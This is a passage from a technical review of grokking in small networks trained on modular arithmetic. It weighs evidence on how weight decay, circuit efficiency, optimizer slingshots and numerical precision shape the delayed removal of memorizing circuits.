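Nanda and colleagues observed sparser frequencies, a falling weight norm and falling test loss, and inferred that weight decay removes the memorizing circuit. They argue that the sum of squared weights falls during both circuit formation and cleanup, and that the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit, so decay favors the Fourier circuit. The timing of the fall is weak evidence on its own, because the sum of squared weights would probably also have fallen if something other than decay had removed the memorizing circuit.

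A run without weight decay gives stronger evidence, since excluded loss did not rise and the Fourier circuit apparently never formed. This shows that decay mattered in this set-up, but it does not isolate the effect of decay during cleanup, because a network that never forms a generalizing circuit has nothing to replace its memorized answers with.

Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of decay more directly, in their experiments with partly mislabeled training data. Let θ be the list of weights belonging to one neuron and g the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Leaving out the learning rate, which only sets the time scale, the size of the neuron changes according to

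½ × rate of change of ‖θ‖² = −θ·g − λ‖θ‖²

The first term on the right is the push from the training loss, and the second is the shrinkage from decay. The decay term is negative for every neuron, so a neuron can grow only if the push from the loss outweighs it. Wang and colleagues compared the 100 neurons whose weights were most concentrated on one frequency with the 100 whose weights were least concentrated. Growth occurred mainly in the first group, while accuracy was improving. The push from the loss came mostly from correctly labeled training examples, with almost none from mislabeled ones.

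Most neurons in these networks shrank toward zero, which supports the view that weight decay removes whatever the training loss does not maintain. This accounting is less informative about grokking itself, because it sorts neurons by how concentrated their frequencies are and does not separate a memorizing circuit from a generalizing one.

### Wrong answers on unseen inputs

A memorizing circuit produces logits for inputs outside the training set as well as for the examples it has stored, but it should not be expected to favor the right answer on those inputs. Varma and colleagues found signs that these wrong answers persist longer than the memorized right ones.

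Varma and colleagues followed one randomly picked run on the same task as the running example. To separate the two circuits, they measured how much of the logits consisted of a sum of waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) over all 56 frequencies, and attributed the rest to memorization. They then tracked how much each part contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The Fourier circuit's contribution overtook the memorizing circuit's by about epoch 1,500, and test loss began to fall at about epoch 3,500. Test loss continued to improve after epoch 4,000, even though the memorizing circuit's contribution was close to zero and the Fourier circuit's was falling. They expect that the network was still removing incorrect logits that the memorizing circuit produced on test inputs.

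"Cleanup" can therefore refer to two removals. One is the removal of memorized right answers on training inputs, which in the running example starts during circuit formation. The other is the removal of wrong answers on unseen inputs, which affects test performance more directly. Training never computes a loss on the test inputs, so the gradient does not act directly on those wrong answers. They fade only when the weights that produce them shrink or change for another reason.

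This distinction may also explain why test loss fell steadily in the made-up example above as the Fourier circuit took over, but stayed flat until about epoch 9,400 in the running example, a real run. We would expect the flat stretch if the wrong answers on unseen inputs faded more slowly than the right answers on training inputs.

The evidence for the later removal is indirect because Varma and colleagues did not isolate the incorrect logits. They also list several flaws in their measure. It tends to overestimate the Fourier circuit and underestimate the memorizing circuit, because both circuits raise the logits of the same answers on the training set. In some other runs, it gave the memorizing circuit large negative logits for answers that the circuit had supposedly memorized. It also tracks only the correct answer's logit, while the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.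 Some memorization of right answers may therefore have remained at epoch 4,000, even though the measured value was near zero.

### Removal while the parameter norm grows

He et al. found a different sequence in their two-layer networks. They also divided their grokking run, which used a weight decay of 2, into three stages. They showed that frequencies can disappear while the parameter norm is still rising.

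They could not use the Gini coefficient of the whole network in the same way, because their networks use every frequency. They measured sparsity within each neuron instead, using the inverse participation ratio. For a list of wave strengths v, this is

(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + …) / (v₁² + v₂² + …)²

It equals 1 when a single wave accounts for everything and 1/n when n waves are equally strong. He and colleagues also tracked |sin D|, where D is again the gap between a neuron's phases. A value near zero normally means the phases match, as the Fourier circuit requires, but the value would also be near zero if the phases were exactly opposed. The measure therefore has to be checked against the test loss or D itself.

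During the first stage, the network memorized its training set while its parameter norm rose quickly. By step 1,000, it had learned the pairs whose reverse was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It memorized those later. Test accuracy also fell to zero, from about 5%. Training thus adds different examples to "the memorizing circuit" of such a network at different times.

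In the second stage, the weaker frequencies in each neuron faded and test loss dropped sharply, as during cleanup in the running example, but the norm was still growing. The third stage began around step 10,000. He and colleagues describe weight decay as the dominant force from then on, slowly bringing test accuracy to nearly 100%.

A sharp fall in the norm is therefore not a reliable sign of cleanup. The difference may come from the strength of decay at each step. He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, so under PyTorch's formula each weight lost 0.02% per step, a fifth of the rate in the running example. The networks also differed in design, modulus and share of the table used for training, so it is hard to single out one cause.

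He and colleagues attribute the fading of the weaker frequencies in the second stage to weight decay. The growing norm shows that the training loss was still pushing weights up, but not what pushed the weaker frequencies down. Decay was fast enough to do it, since a weight without support from the gradient would have lost about 86% of its size by step 10,000. But the gradient could also have reduced the weaker frequencies directly, if they were hurting the network's answers on training examples.

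### Measures that need no known circuit

Researchers must reverse engineer the finished network before they can compute restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues needed considerable manual work to do this for a one-layer transformer, and they say that larger networks will probably need automated methods or measures that do not depend on the task. They also have no threshold for predicting when test performance will jump. Computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value gives similar curves without requiring researchers to know which frequencies the network will end up using. However, they must still know that the network computes with waves.

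Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, proposed measures that depend only on the correct labels. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into logits. To compute one measure, the critical dimension, they project the representations onto random directions and find the smallest number of directions at which flat boundaries still separate the different answers at least half the time. A lower number means the encoder separates the answers more robustly. For another measure, they replace the readout with a new one trained on the same examples with regularization. If the new readout is more accurate than the network's own, the representation contains useful information that the network is not yet using well.

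Chou and colleagues applied these measures to addition modulo 113, to reorderings of five objects, and to sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs. The representations improved gradually before test accuracy rose, while the readout remained overfitted to the training examples. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that circuits form gradually, and measuring it required no knowledge of Fourier waves. Chou and colleagues also used the measures to show that an earlier demonstration of grokking on images of handwritten digits was misleading, because the apparent delay arose from an unusual training set-up that had damaged the representations early on.

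Dividing a network into encoder and readout does not separate its generalizing circuits from its memorizing ones. A memorizing circuit can use weights in both parts, and in the networks He and colleagues studied, it shared neurons with the generalizing circuit. The measures are therefore better for tracking the growth of useful features than for showing when memorization disappears.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested the role of weight decay by copying the complete state of a network during the long plateau, raising or lowering the decay for a short period, and then returning it to its original value. Any later difference in when the copy generalized was an effect of that change. They did this at 23,926 points in 70 runs, on modular addition, sparse parity, and a task that asks whether two numbers have the same parity.

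One of their parity-matching runs reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 375 and 95% test accuracy about 9,250 epochs later. Changing the weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on the timing. From then on, more decay led to earlier generalization and less decay delayed it, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared. The other tasks followed the same order on different time scales.

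Lin and Wang also checked whether the altered copies reached a solution similar to the original run's. They mixed each copy's weights with the original's in different proportions and measured the test loss of the mixtures. After early changes, the loss was often high, which suggests that the two networks had reached different solutions. The loss stayed low after late changes, although these still affected timing. Late in the plateau, decay therefore seems mainly to control how quickly the network approaches a solution that is already largely determined.

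This is better causal evidence than a comparison of whole runs with and without decay, because each copy shares the original's history up to the change. It also shows that the parameter norm is of little use for tracking progress. Across 30 runs on the parity-matching task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of memorization throughout the plateau, and its small changes were almost unrelated to the emergence of the ordered effects. Restricted loss, which Lin and Wang adapted to this task, was also a poor early indicator, since it began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

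The method shows that weight decay controls the timing of generalization, but it does not identify which weights decay removes, so it cannot distinguish the growth of a generalizing circuit from the removal of a memorizing one. It also takes a lot of computation, since mapping the single run described above required 3,310 altered copies. Researchers can calculate each shift in timing only after both the copy and the original have generalized.

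## Cleanup as pressure toward lower parameter norm

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so a difference between the circuits must explain why it removes the memorizing circuit and not the Fourier circuit. Varma and colleagues proposed that this difference is circuit efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. If the Fourier circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, the network can lower its parameter norm without losing accuracy by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

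### Three ingredients

Training loss and weight decay balance separately for each circuit. An efficient circuit produces higher logits per unit of parameter norm, so it ends up larger than an inefficient one.

Grokking requires a task that allows both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn, so that memorization dominates at first. Efficiency is hard to define exactly because the ratio of logit to parameter norm changes as a circuit grows. Varma and colleagues therefore scale all circuits to the same average logit and define the most efficient circuit as the one with the lowest norm.

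They checked that these ingredients are enough with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. The generalizing table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer on every input. The memorizing table does the same on training inputs but gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer on test inputs. The simulation learns only a strength for each table, w_G and w_M, and adds the tables' logits after scaling them by these strengths. At a strength of 1, the tables have parameter norms P_G = 1 and P_M = 2 (unrelated to the modulus P), so the memorizing table is less efficient.

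To control how fast each table is learned, the team made each strength the product of two numbers and let gradient descent adjust both. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a product of two small numbers grows slowly at first. One number in each product starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing table and at 0.005 for the generalizing table, so the generalizing table's strength starts growing 40,000 times more slowly. This resembles Nanda and Lieberum's guess that each part of the Fourier circuit is of little use until the others exist.

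With all three ingredients, the memorizing table dominated until around step 2,500, when the generalizing table began to grow noticeably. The generalizing table then took over, the total norm fell, and test loss dropped after a delay, as in grokking. Raising P_G to 4 made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, and it never grew, so test loss stayed high. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The case without a generalizing table needs no simulation, because nothing else in the model gets test inputs right.

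The simulation starts with both circuits complete, whereas a real network has to build them. The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but not that real networks have them. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' work on the Fourier circuit had already provided evidence that a generalizing circuit exists and forms slowly, but the claim about efficiency still needed support.

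### Why memorizing becomes more expensive

The argument for the efficiency claim involves two networks, one trained on a set of examples and the other on the same set plus one more. If the second network were more efficient, it would also have been the better solution for the smaller set, and training on that set should have produced it. So, on average, efficiency cannot rise as the training set grows.

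When an example is added to the training set, a network that uses the rule already gets it right, so its weights can stay as they are. A network that memorizes will usually get the new example wrong and need a larger parameter norm to store it. The norm needed to memorize the training set therefore grows with nearly every added example, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same.

Memorizing a handful of examples presumably takes a smaller parameter norm than computing sines and cosines. Varma and colleagues concluded that the two norms should cross at what they call the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the generalizing circuit above this size, so grokking can happen, and favors memorization below it. They predicted that even a network that had already grokked would stop generalizing if its training continued on a dataset below the critical size. A task with few possible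 inputs might never have enough examples to reach that size.

The strength of the decay should not move this point, because changing it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. It should only affect how long a network takes to converge to the circuit with the lower penalty.

### Measuring the two efficiencies

To measure how much parameter norm each circuit needs to produce a given logit, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one of the circuits. They got networks that only memorize by giving every training pair a random answer, which leaves no rule to learn. For the generalizing circuit, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which sums of waves in a + b − c accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They used the one-layer transformer and task from the running example, and varied the training set size, the weight decay and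 the random starting weights. For each run, they recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the correct answer.

The results matched the prediction. Among memorizing networks with similar logits, those trained on more examples had larger parameter norms, while the norms of generalizing networks with similar logits did not depend on the number of examples.

The results varied widely between random starts, though. A plot of all the generalizing networks seems to show no relation between norm and logit, which appears only among runs with the same random start and training-set size. Memorizing networks varied even more, and the best were more efficient than some generalizing networks. The team suspects that many different circuits can carry out the same method with different efficiency, and that the random start determines which one the network learns. The choice of key frequencies would be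 one source of these differences.

Random answers may also make memorization seem to require a larger parameter norm than it does in a normal run. A network that memorizes real sums can treat a + b and b + a as the same, but this shortcut fails with random answers because the two orders usually have different answers. The measurements are good evidence that the norm required for memorization rises with the number of examples, but weaker evidence about where it exceeds the norm required for the Fourier circuit.

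The team estimated that the critical dataset size for addition modulo 113 was somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the table. But the figure depends on a network's starting weights. Networks that began with a complete Fourier circuit still had a test accuracy of about 70% after further training on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that began with random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to do as well. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits form.

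### Shrinking a circuit without deleting it

Efficiency determines which circuit ends up stronger, but the weaker one does not necessarily disappear. The outcome depends on how a circuit's norm grows with its strength. In a network of κ layers with ReLU neurons and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by some number n multiplies the logits by n^κ. Making the logits w times larger therefore takes weights only w^(1/κ) times larger. On this basis, Varma and colleagues model the total squared norm, which weight decay penalizes, as

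P_G² × w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² × w_M^(2/κ)

Suppose the two circuits must together supply a logit of 10 on the training examples, so w_G + w_M = 10, and let P_G = 1 and P_M = 2 as in the simulation. For κ = 1 the total squared parameter norm is w_G² + 4w_M². It is smallest when the derivatives of the two terms are equal, 2w_G = 8w_M, which gives w_G = 8 and w_M = 2. The squared norm is then 80, compared with 100 for the generalizing circuit alone and 400 for the memorizing circuit alone. The minimum keeps some memorization because a circuit adds very little to the squared norm when its strength is near zero.

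For κ = 3 the cost is w_G^(2/3) + 4w_M^(2/3). The first units of strength in a circuit add the most cost, so putting all the strength into one circuit is better than splitting it. The cost is 4.6 for the generalizing circuit alone and 18.6 for the memorizing circuit alone, and no mixture has a cost below 4.6. But pure memorization is also a local minimum, where any small change raises the cost. Moving strength to the generalizing circuit raises the cost until that circuit has about 0.15 units out of 10, after which the cost falls.

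| κ | Generalizing circuit | Memorizing circuit | Is pure memorization a local minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | No |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | 1.1 | No |
| 1.5 | 9.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

These results agree with a theorem that Varma and colleagues proved for any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training examples. If κ is at least 2, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, it uses all of them, each with a strength proportional to

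P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

where P is that circuit's norm. For κ = 1 the exponent is −2, so a circuit with twice the norm gets a quarter of the strength, as in the split of 8 and 2. Their own simulation used κ = 1.2, for which the exponent is −3 and the memorizing table keeps an eighth of the generalizing table's strength. The theorem describes only the best solution, and gradient descent need not reach it from a point of pure memorization.

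A network can have perfect test accuracy while some memorization remains. With the split of 8 and 2, the right answer on a test input has a logit of 8 and the memorized wrong answer has a logit of 2. Among 113 possible answers, the network gives the right one a probability of 96%, so its test accuracy is perfect even though memorization still contributes a fifth of the right answer's logit on training inputs.

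It is unclear which value of κ suits a real network. The running example has six weight matrices on the path to the logits, which suggests a κ well above 2 and complete removal. Yet the networks behave more as if κ were below 2. Varma and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data, all starting from a complete Fourier circuit, and found that the ratio between the two circuits' contributions changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the training set size varied. A κ above 2 would predict an abrupt switch from one circuit to the other. The experiment also gave some evidence of local minima, because networks that started from a Fourier circuit always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. However, training on so few examples is extremely slow, and the networks with random starts may not have finished.

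The calculation also treats weight decay as a penalty added to the loss, but the experiments used AdamW, which may not minimize the sum of loss and penalty. The exact split is therefore best read as an illustration of how decay can leave a weakened circuit in place.

### Data size and decay strength in the running example

Nanda and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the table. With small shares the networks did not generalize, with larger shares they grokked, and with the largest they generalized immediately, which broadly fits the theory. The training loss fell equally fast at every share, so more data sped up generalization without slowing memorization.

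The runs that failed with 10 or 20% of the pairs are weak evidence about where the critical dataset size lies, because they may have been too short. Varma and colleagues trained one network on 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% near epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, and then reached 100%. That run took about 450 times as long as the runs that Nanda and colleagues counted as failures. The networks trained on 20% of the table saw 2,554 pairs, well above the estimated critical size, so they might also have generalized eventually. The theory does not explain why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks, and Varma and colleagues list this as an open puzzle.

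The number of available pairs depends on the modulus. For addition modulo 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on this share never generalized with the usual weight decay of 1, but grokked with a decay of 5. For a modulus of 401, 30% is about 48,000 pairs, and networks generalized at once with every decay from 0.3 to 8. They also did so with 20% of that table, but with 5% or 10% they memorized and never generalized. Even 10% is about 16,000 pairs, more than the whole table for a modulus of 113. If these training sets were below the critical size, that size must grow considerably with the modulus.

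The results for modulus 53 are a problem for the theory. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing so few pairs takes little parameter norm, so stronger decay is needed to favor the rule. But on the efficiency account, the strength of decay doesn't affect which circuit needs less norm. The results could still fit the theory if the networks with a decay of 1 were only slow to generalize. If the delay is inversely proportional to the decay, any network that needed more than 8,000 epochs with a decay of 5 would have needed more than 40,000 with a decay of 1, and would have looked like a failure.

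Nanda and colleagues also write that weaker decay leads to slower grokking, but the numbers in the same sentence show the opposite. They give about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 for a decay of 1, and 20,000 for a decay of 3. The caption of the accompanying plot supports the written claim, as does Nanda and Lieberum's much slower run with a decay of 0.01. The first and last epoch counts were probably swapped, in which case the delay would be very roughly inversely proportional to the decay. As printed, the numbers are not reliable evidence in either direction.

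### Moving among solutions that fit the data

Circuit efficiency describes where training should end up. A separate line of mathematical work, which doesn't refer to circuits, describes how a network gets there. A network with many weights can usually fit its training examples with a huge number of different weight settings, which form a connected surface in the space of all possible weights. Once the network has reached this surface, weight decay can move it along the surface toward smaller weights without changing its answers on the training examples.

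Boursier and colleagues made this precise for very weak decay. Let F be the training loss and w the list of weights. In continuous time, the weights change at the rate −∇F(w) − λw, where ∇F is the gradient. On a slow clock that counts time in units of 1/λ, the rate becomes

−w − (1/λ) × ∇F(w)

As λ approaches zero, the second term becomes so strong that it holds the weights on the surface of solutions. Only the part of −w that points along the surface can still move them. The weights therefore move in the direction that reduces their norm most steeply without worsening the fit.

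A network with just two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose its output is xy times its input and the training examples require xy = 1, so every point on the curve xy = 1 is a solution. Multiplying out the update shows that

rate of change of (x² − y²) = −2λ(x² − y²)

whatever the training loss is, as long as it depends only on the product xy. Without decay, the imbalance between the two weights never changes. If the network first fits the data at x = 4 and y = 0.25, it stays there. With weak decay, 99% of the imbalance disappears after a time of about 2.3/λ. Both weights end up close to 1, and the norm falls from 4.0 to 1.4.

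In this example, the network's predictions hardly change on any input, so the norm can fall without any change in generalization. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem by itself does not imply better test loss. They rely on the observation that solutions with lower norms often generalize better. Their theorem also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay. This rules out classification tasks that a network can get entirely right, such as the running example, because increasing the weights would always lower the loss further.

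In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved a result that does cover classification. They studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and which start with weights s times larger than usual, where s is large. Early in training, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights by time t to about s × exp(−λt) times their usual starting size, while their relative proportions hardly change. Because the weights are so large, tiny adjustments are enough to fit the training examples. The network therefore acts like a simple model that combines fixed, random features, and it fits the examples without learning better ones.

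This stops working when s × exp(−λt) falls to about 1, at time

t ≈ (1/λ) × log s

Fitting the data then requires substantial changes in the weights' proportions, and the network moves toward solutions that separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest margin for a given norm. Lyu and colleagues proved that this switch is sharp when s is large and λ is small. For any small fraction ε, the network is still in the early regime at 1 − ε times the switching time and has left it by 1 + ε times that time. This is one explanation for why test accuracy can jump, but the proof covers only smooth networks and, for classification, only two-class tasks.

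Their experiments on addition modulo 97 followed the same pattern. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, a two-layer network reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. At these settings, decay alone takes about five million steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its size, so the delay has the expected order of magnitude. The network generalized later with larger starting weights and earlier with stronger decay, until the decay was too strong for it to fit its training examples.

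Lyu and colleagues also found a flaw in Liu and colleagues' earlier explanation that networks generalize when their norm enters a favorable range. In networks like those Lyu and colleagues studied, shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes the size of the logits but not the ranking of the answers, so every set of answers available at one norm is also available at any other. A low norm therefore cannot produce better answers by itself. The answers depend on the proportions of the weights that training selects while decay keeps the norm down.

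Pressure toward a low norm improves generalization only when the solution that generalizes also has the lower norm. Lyu and colleagues constructed a simple classification task on which a network had perfect test accuracy at first, then suddenly lost accuracy as weight decay moved it to a solution that generalized poorly. They call this "misgrokking". In a companion task where the right answer depended on only three inputs, the same kind of network grokked.

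### How the delay depends on the training settings

If slow shrinkage causes the delay, its length should follow from the training settings. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculated it for networks trained with momentum, which means that each step includes a fraction β of the previous one. Consider a direction in which the weights can move without affecting any training prediction. The training loss has no influence there. If the decay takes the form of a penalty in the loss, the position q in that direction changes from step to step as follows:

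next q = (1 + β − ηλ) × (current q) − β × (previous q)

When the decay is weak, q soon shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β) at every step. The number of steps it takes to shrink from one size to another is therefore about

(1 − β)/(ηλ) × log(first size / second size)

With β = 0.9, momentum makes the decay act ten times as fast, because the penalty's gradient accumulates over successive steps. If the optimizer applies the decay directly to the weights, this does not happen, and the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) instead. Kim confirmed the difference in a simple model that can be solved exactly.

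Kim also distinguishes two kinds of direction in which decay shrinks the weights equally fast. Movement in the first kind, such as along the curve xy = 1, leaves all predictions unchanged. Movement in the second kind leaves predictions on the training inputs unchanged but alters those on unseen inputs, so only this movement can affect test loss.

These results are exact for models that are linear in their weights, so Kim tested the delay on a small nonlinear network learning addition modulo 17. The network reached perfect training accuracy after about 400 steps and 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then trained it with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. Among the runs that generalized in time, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01 where the theory predicts 1. These runs all used the same starting weights and training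 pairs, so the test doesn't measure variation between random starts. The theory fit the details less well than the overall scaling. The directions Kim identified at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell, apparently because the network was still changing its features.

Larger experiments showed the same dependence on ηλ. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and decays. For both architectures, the time to generalization was proportional to 1/(ηλ) wherever grokking occurred. Strong enough decay prevented generalization, and even stronger decay prevented the networks from fitting their training examples. In their theory, decay always leaves a small error on the training examples, and this error drives the growth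 of the Fourier features that the network still represents poorly.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) adds the size of the fall in norm. It gives the delay, up to a constant factor, as

(1/γ) × log(squared norm after memorizing / squared norm after grokking)

where γ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights. This rate is ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW. In 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, an inverse relation to the decay explained 97% of the variation in the delay, and an inverse relation to the learning rate explained 92%.

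In the running example, 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 epochs, and cleanup starts about 8,000 epochs after memorization ends. The order of magnitude is right, but the unspecified constant makes this a weak test. Lin and Wang's experiments are harder to reconcile with a delay that depends on a falling norm, since the norm in their parity-matching runs barely changed during the plateau.

The scaling also does not identify the mechanism. As Pracher and colleagues point out, linear models that never learn new features can show the same dependence on 1/(ηλ). The law is strong evidence that weight decay controls how fast grokking happens in these experiments, but the evidence that the network replaces one circuit with another comes from the Fourier analysis and the efficiency measurements. None of this explains grokking in networks trained without weight decay.

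*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests the norm's role more directly by holding the parameter norm fixed during training. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. When the norm was free to change, its value at the time of grokking depended on weight decay but hardly on the learning rate. Across learning rates, that value varied by about 3%, while the time to grok varied fourfold.

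A network can thus generalize without any fall in its total norm. Circuit efficiency is consistent with this result, although the result seems to count against the idea that cleanup is a search for smaller weights. In the worked example with κ = 1, the split of 8 and 2 has a squared norm of 80 and produces a training logit of 10. If the memorizing circuit used that entire norm, it would produce a logit of only about 4.5. With 113 possible answers, the training loss would be about 0.8 instead of 0.005. At a fixed norm, the training loss alone therefore favors moving weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. The memorizing circuit is at a disadvantage because it produces a smaller logit per unit of norm, which matters whenever the norm is limited, whether by weight decay or by an experimenter.

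## Delayed generalization without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency argument is much weaker when nothing limits the parameter norm, because a memorizing circuit can then produce larger logits by growing its weights. Yet some networks generalize long after memorizing while their weights keep growing. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, on division modulo 97. Whether a network needs decay to grok seems to depend on its design, its optimizer and the precision of its arithmetic.

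### Replacing weight decay in the running example

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer memorized its training pairs but showed no sign of generalizing or of forming a Fourier circuit. They call this result typical but plot it for only one random initialization.

The network might have generalized eventually, but other experiments with weak decay make this doubtful. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network without attention and found average delays of about 25,000 steps with a decay of 0.001, 45,000 with 0.0005 and 220,000 with 0.0001. The delay multiplied by the decay is nearly constant, at 22 to 25. At a decay of 0.00001, the delay should therefore exceed two million steps, and none of their three runs at that setting had generalized when training stopped at 400,000 steps. If the pattern holds at zero decay, the network never generalizes, so if a network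 does generalize late without decay, something else must be causing it.

Nanda and colleagues then tried two substitutes for decay, with three random starts at each setting. One was dropout, which does not shrink the weights. All three networks grokked when dropout switched off each neuron with probability p = 0.2 or 0.5, but not with p = 0.8. These networks fit the Fourier circuit more loosely, especially at p = 0.2, where cosines of the key frequencies explained 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits and test accuracy was about 99.6%. At p = 0.5, the cosines explained 86 to 89% of the variance.

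The other substitute, an ℓ1 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. No network grokked with it. Nanda and colleagues guess that dropout and weight decay both lead a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier circuit requires. An ℓ1 penalty instead favors a few active neurons, which would make the network use more frequencies.

However, the comparison is unfair, because AdamW rescaled the ℓ1 penalty, which Nanda and colleagues put in the loss, but does not rescale weight decay. The strengths they tried, 1, 10 and 100, may also have been far too high. If the penalty was the plain sum of absolute weights, then at a strength of 1, any network whose absolute weights add up to more than 4.7 does worse than a network with every weight at zero, which has a loss of 4.7 and no penalty. The embedding alone has over 14,000 weights. Trying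 higher strengths would not have helped, because the optimizer divides each gradient by its typical size, so the penalty's strength cancels out once the penalty dominates the gradient.

### Penalties on other quantities

An ℓ1 penalty can produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a two-layer, attention-free network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked with an ℓ1 penalty, with the usual penalty on squared weights, and with a penalty on the nuclear norm, which favors weight matrices with few independent directions. With the ℓ1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the parameters rose without harming generalization. This is evidence against the guess that ℓ1 penalties rule out the Fourier circuit, although accuracy alone does not show which circuit the network learned.

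A penalty can improve the solution while increasing the parameter norm. Suppose the training data require x + 2y = 2, and the true rule is x = 0, y = 1. The solution with the smallest norm is x = 0.4, y = 0.8, which has a norm of 0.89 and absolute values that add up to 1.2. The true rule has a larger norm, 1, but its absolute values add up to only 1. An ℓ1 penalty therefore moves the weights from the smallest-norm solution to the true rule, while weight decay would push them back toward the smallest-norm solution.

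Notsawo and colleagues proved a general version of this for small penalties. The network first fits its training data while staying near its starting weights. It then reduces the penalized quantity over a number of steps proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

This two-stage process applies to many quantities besides the squared norm. The second stage improves generalization only if the rule behind the data scores well on the quantity being reduced. When linear models were trained to recover a sparse vector (one with few nonzero entries), weight decay produced an abrupt change in test error, but the models still failed to generalize. An ℓ1 penalty led to the correct vector. With a deeper version of the model, gradient descent found sparse vectors without any explicit penalty.

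So the penalty need not be on the parameter norm, but these shallow models and modular-addition networks were all trained with some penalty. Networks trained without any penalty are harder to explain with the norm account.

### Slingshots in adaptive optimizers

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment of Power and colleagues with a two-layer transformer, using Adam without weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on the unseen half of the data began to improve only after step 100,000.

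During the plateau, the norm of the network's last layer went through repeated cycles. It grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low and the earlier layers' features hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the features changed quickly while the norm levelled off. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot. Without explicit regularization, networks grokked almost only when slingshots began.

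They trace slingshots to the way Adam rescales gradients. In simplified form, for a gradient g and a learning rate η, the optimizer changes a weight by

−η × g / (|g| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, this rule is sure to settle at the minimum if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the default ε of 0.00000001, that limit is 0.00002. Plain gradient descent has a limit of 2/η, or 2,000. Adam can therefore become unstable on a surface that plain gradient descent would handle easily, and Thilak and colleagues did find peaks in curvature when the norm stopped growing. They saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and a similar optimizer called RMSProp, but not with plain gradient descent, with or without momentum.

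Raising ε made slingshots rarer and delayed grokking. At the highest value, ε = 0.00001, the network had no slingshots and had not generalized after 500,000 steps. This links slingshots to grokking, but raising ε also slows learning in general. For a gradient of 0.00000001, the formula gives a step about 500 times smaller at the highest ε than at the default. The network may have failed to generalize because it had almost stopped learning, not because it lacked slingshots.

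Nanda and colleagues also saw slingshots in their two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer networks grokked without them, so slingshots aren't necessary when there is weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that in networks without decay, slingshots act as implicit regularization that favors the simpler solution. If so, the network doesn't reach that solution by steadily reducing its norm, since the norm of the last layer keeps growing between plateaus.

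### Rounding errors in the softmax

Some networks may fail to grok without decay simply because computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss in the running example, log(1 + 112 × exp(−m)), is therefore exactly zero once the margin m exceeds about 21, and the correct answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. The finished network in that example, trained with decay, had margins of about 20, but without decay nothing stops the logits from growing past the limit. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about 41, so higher precision only postpones the problem.

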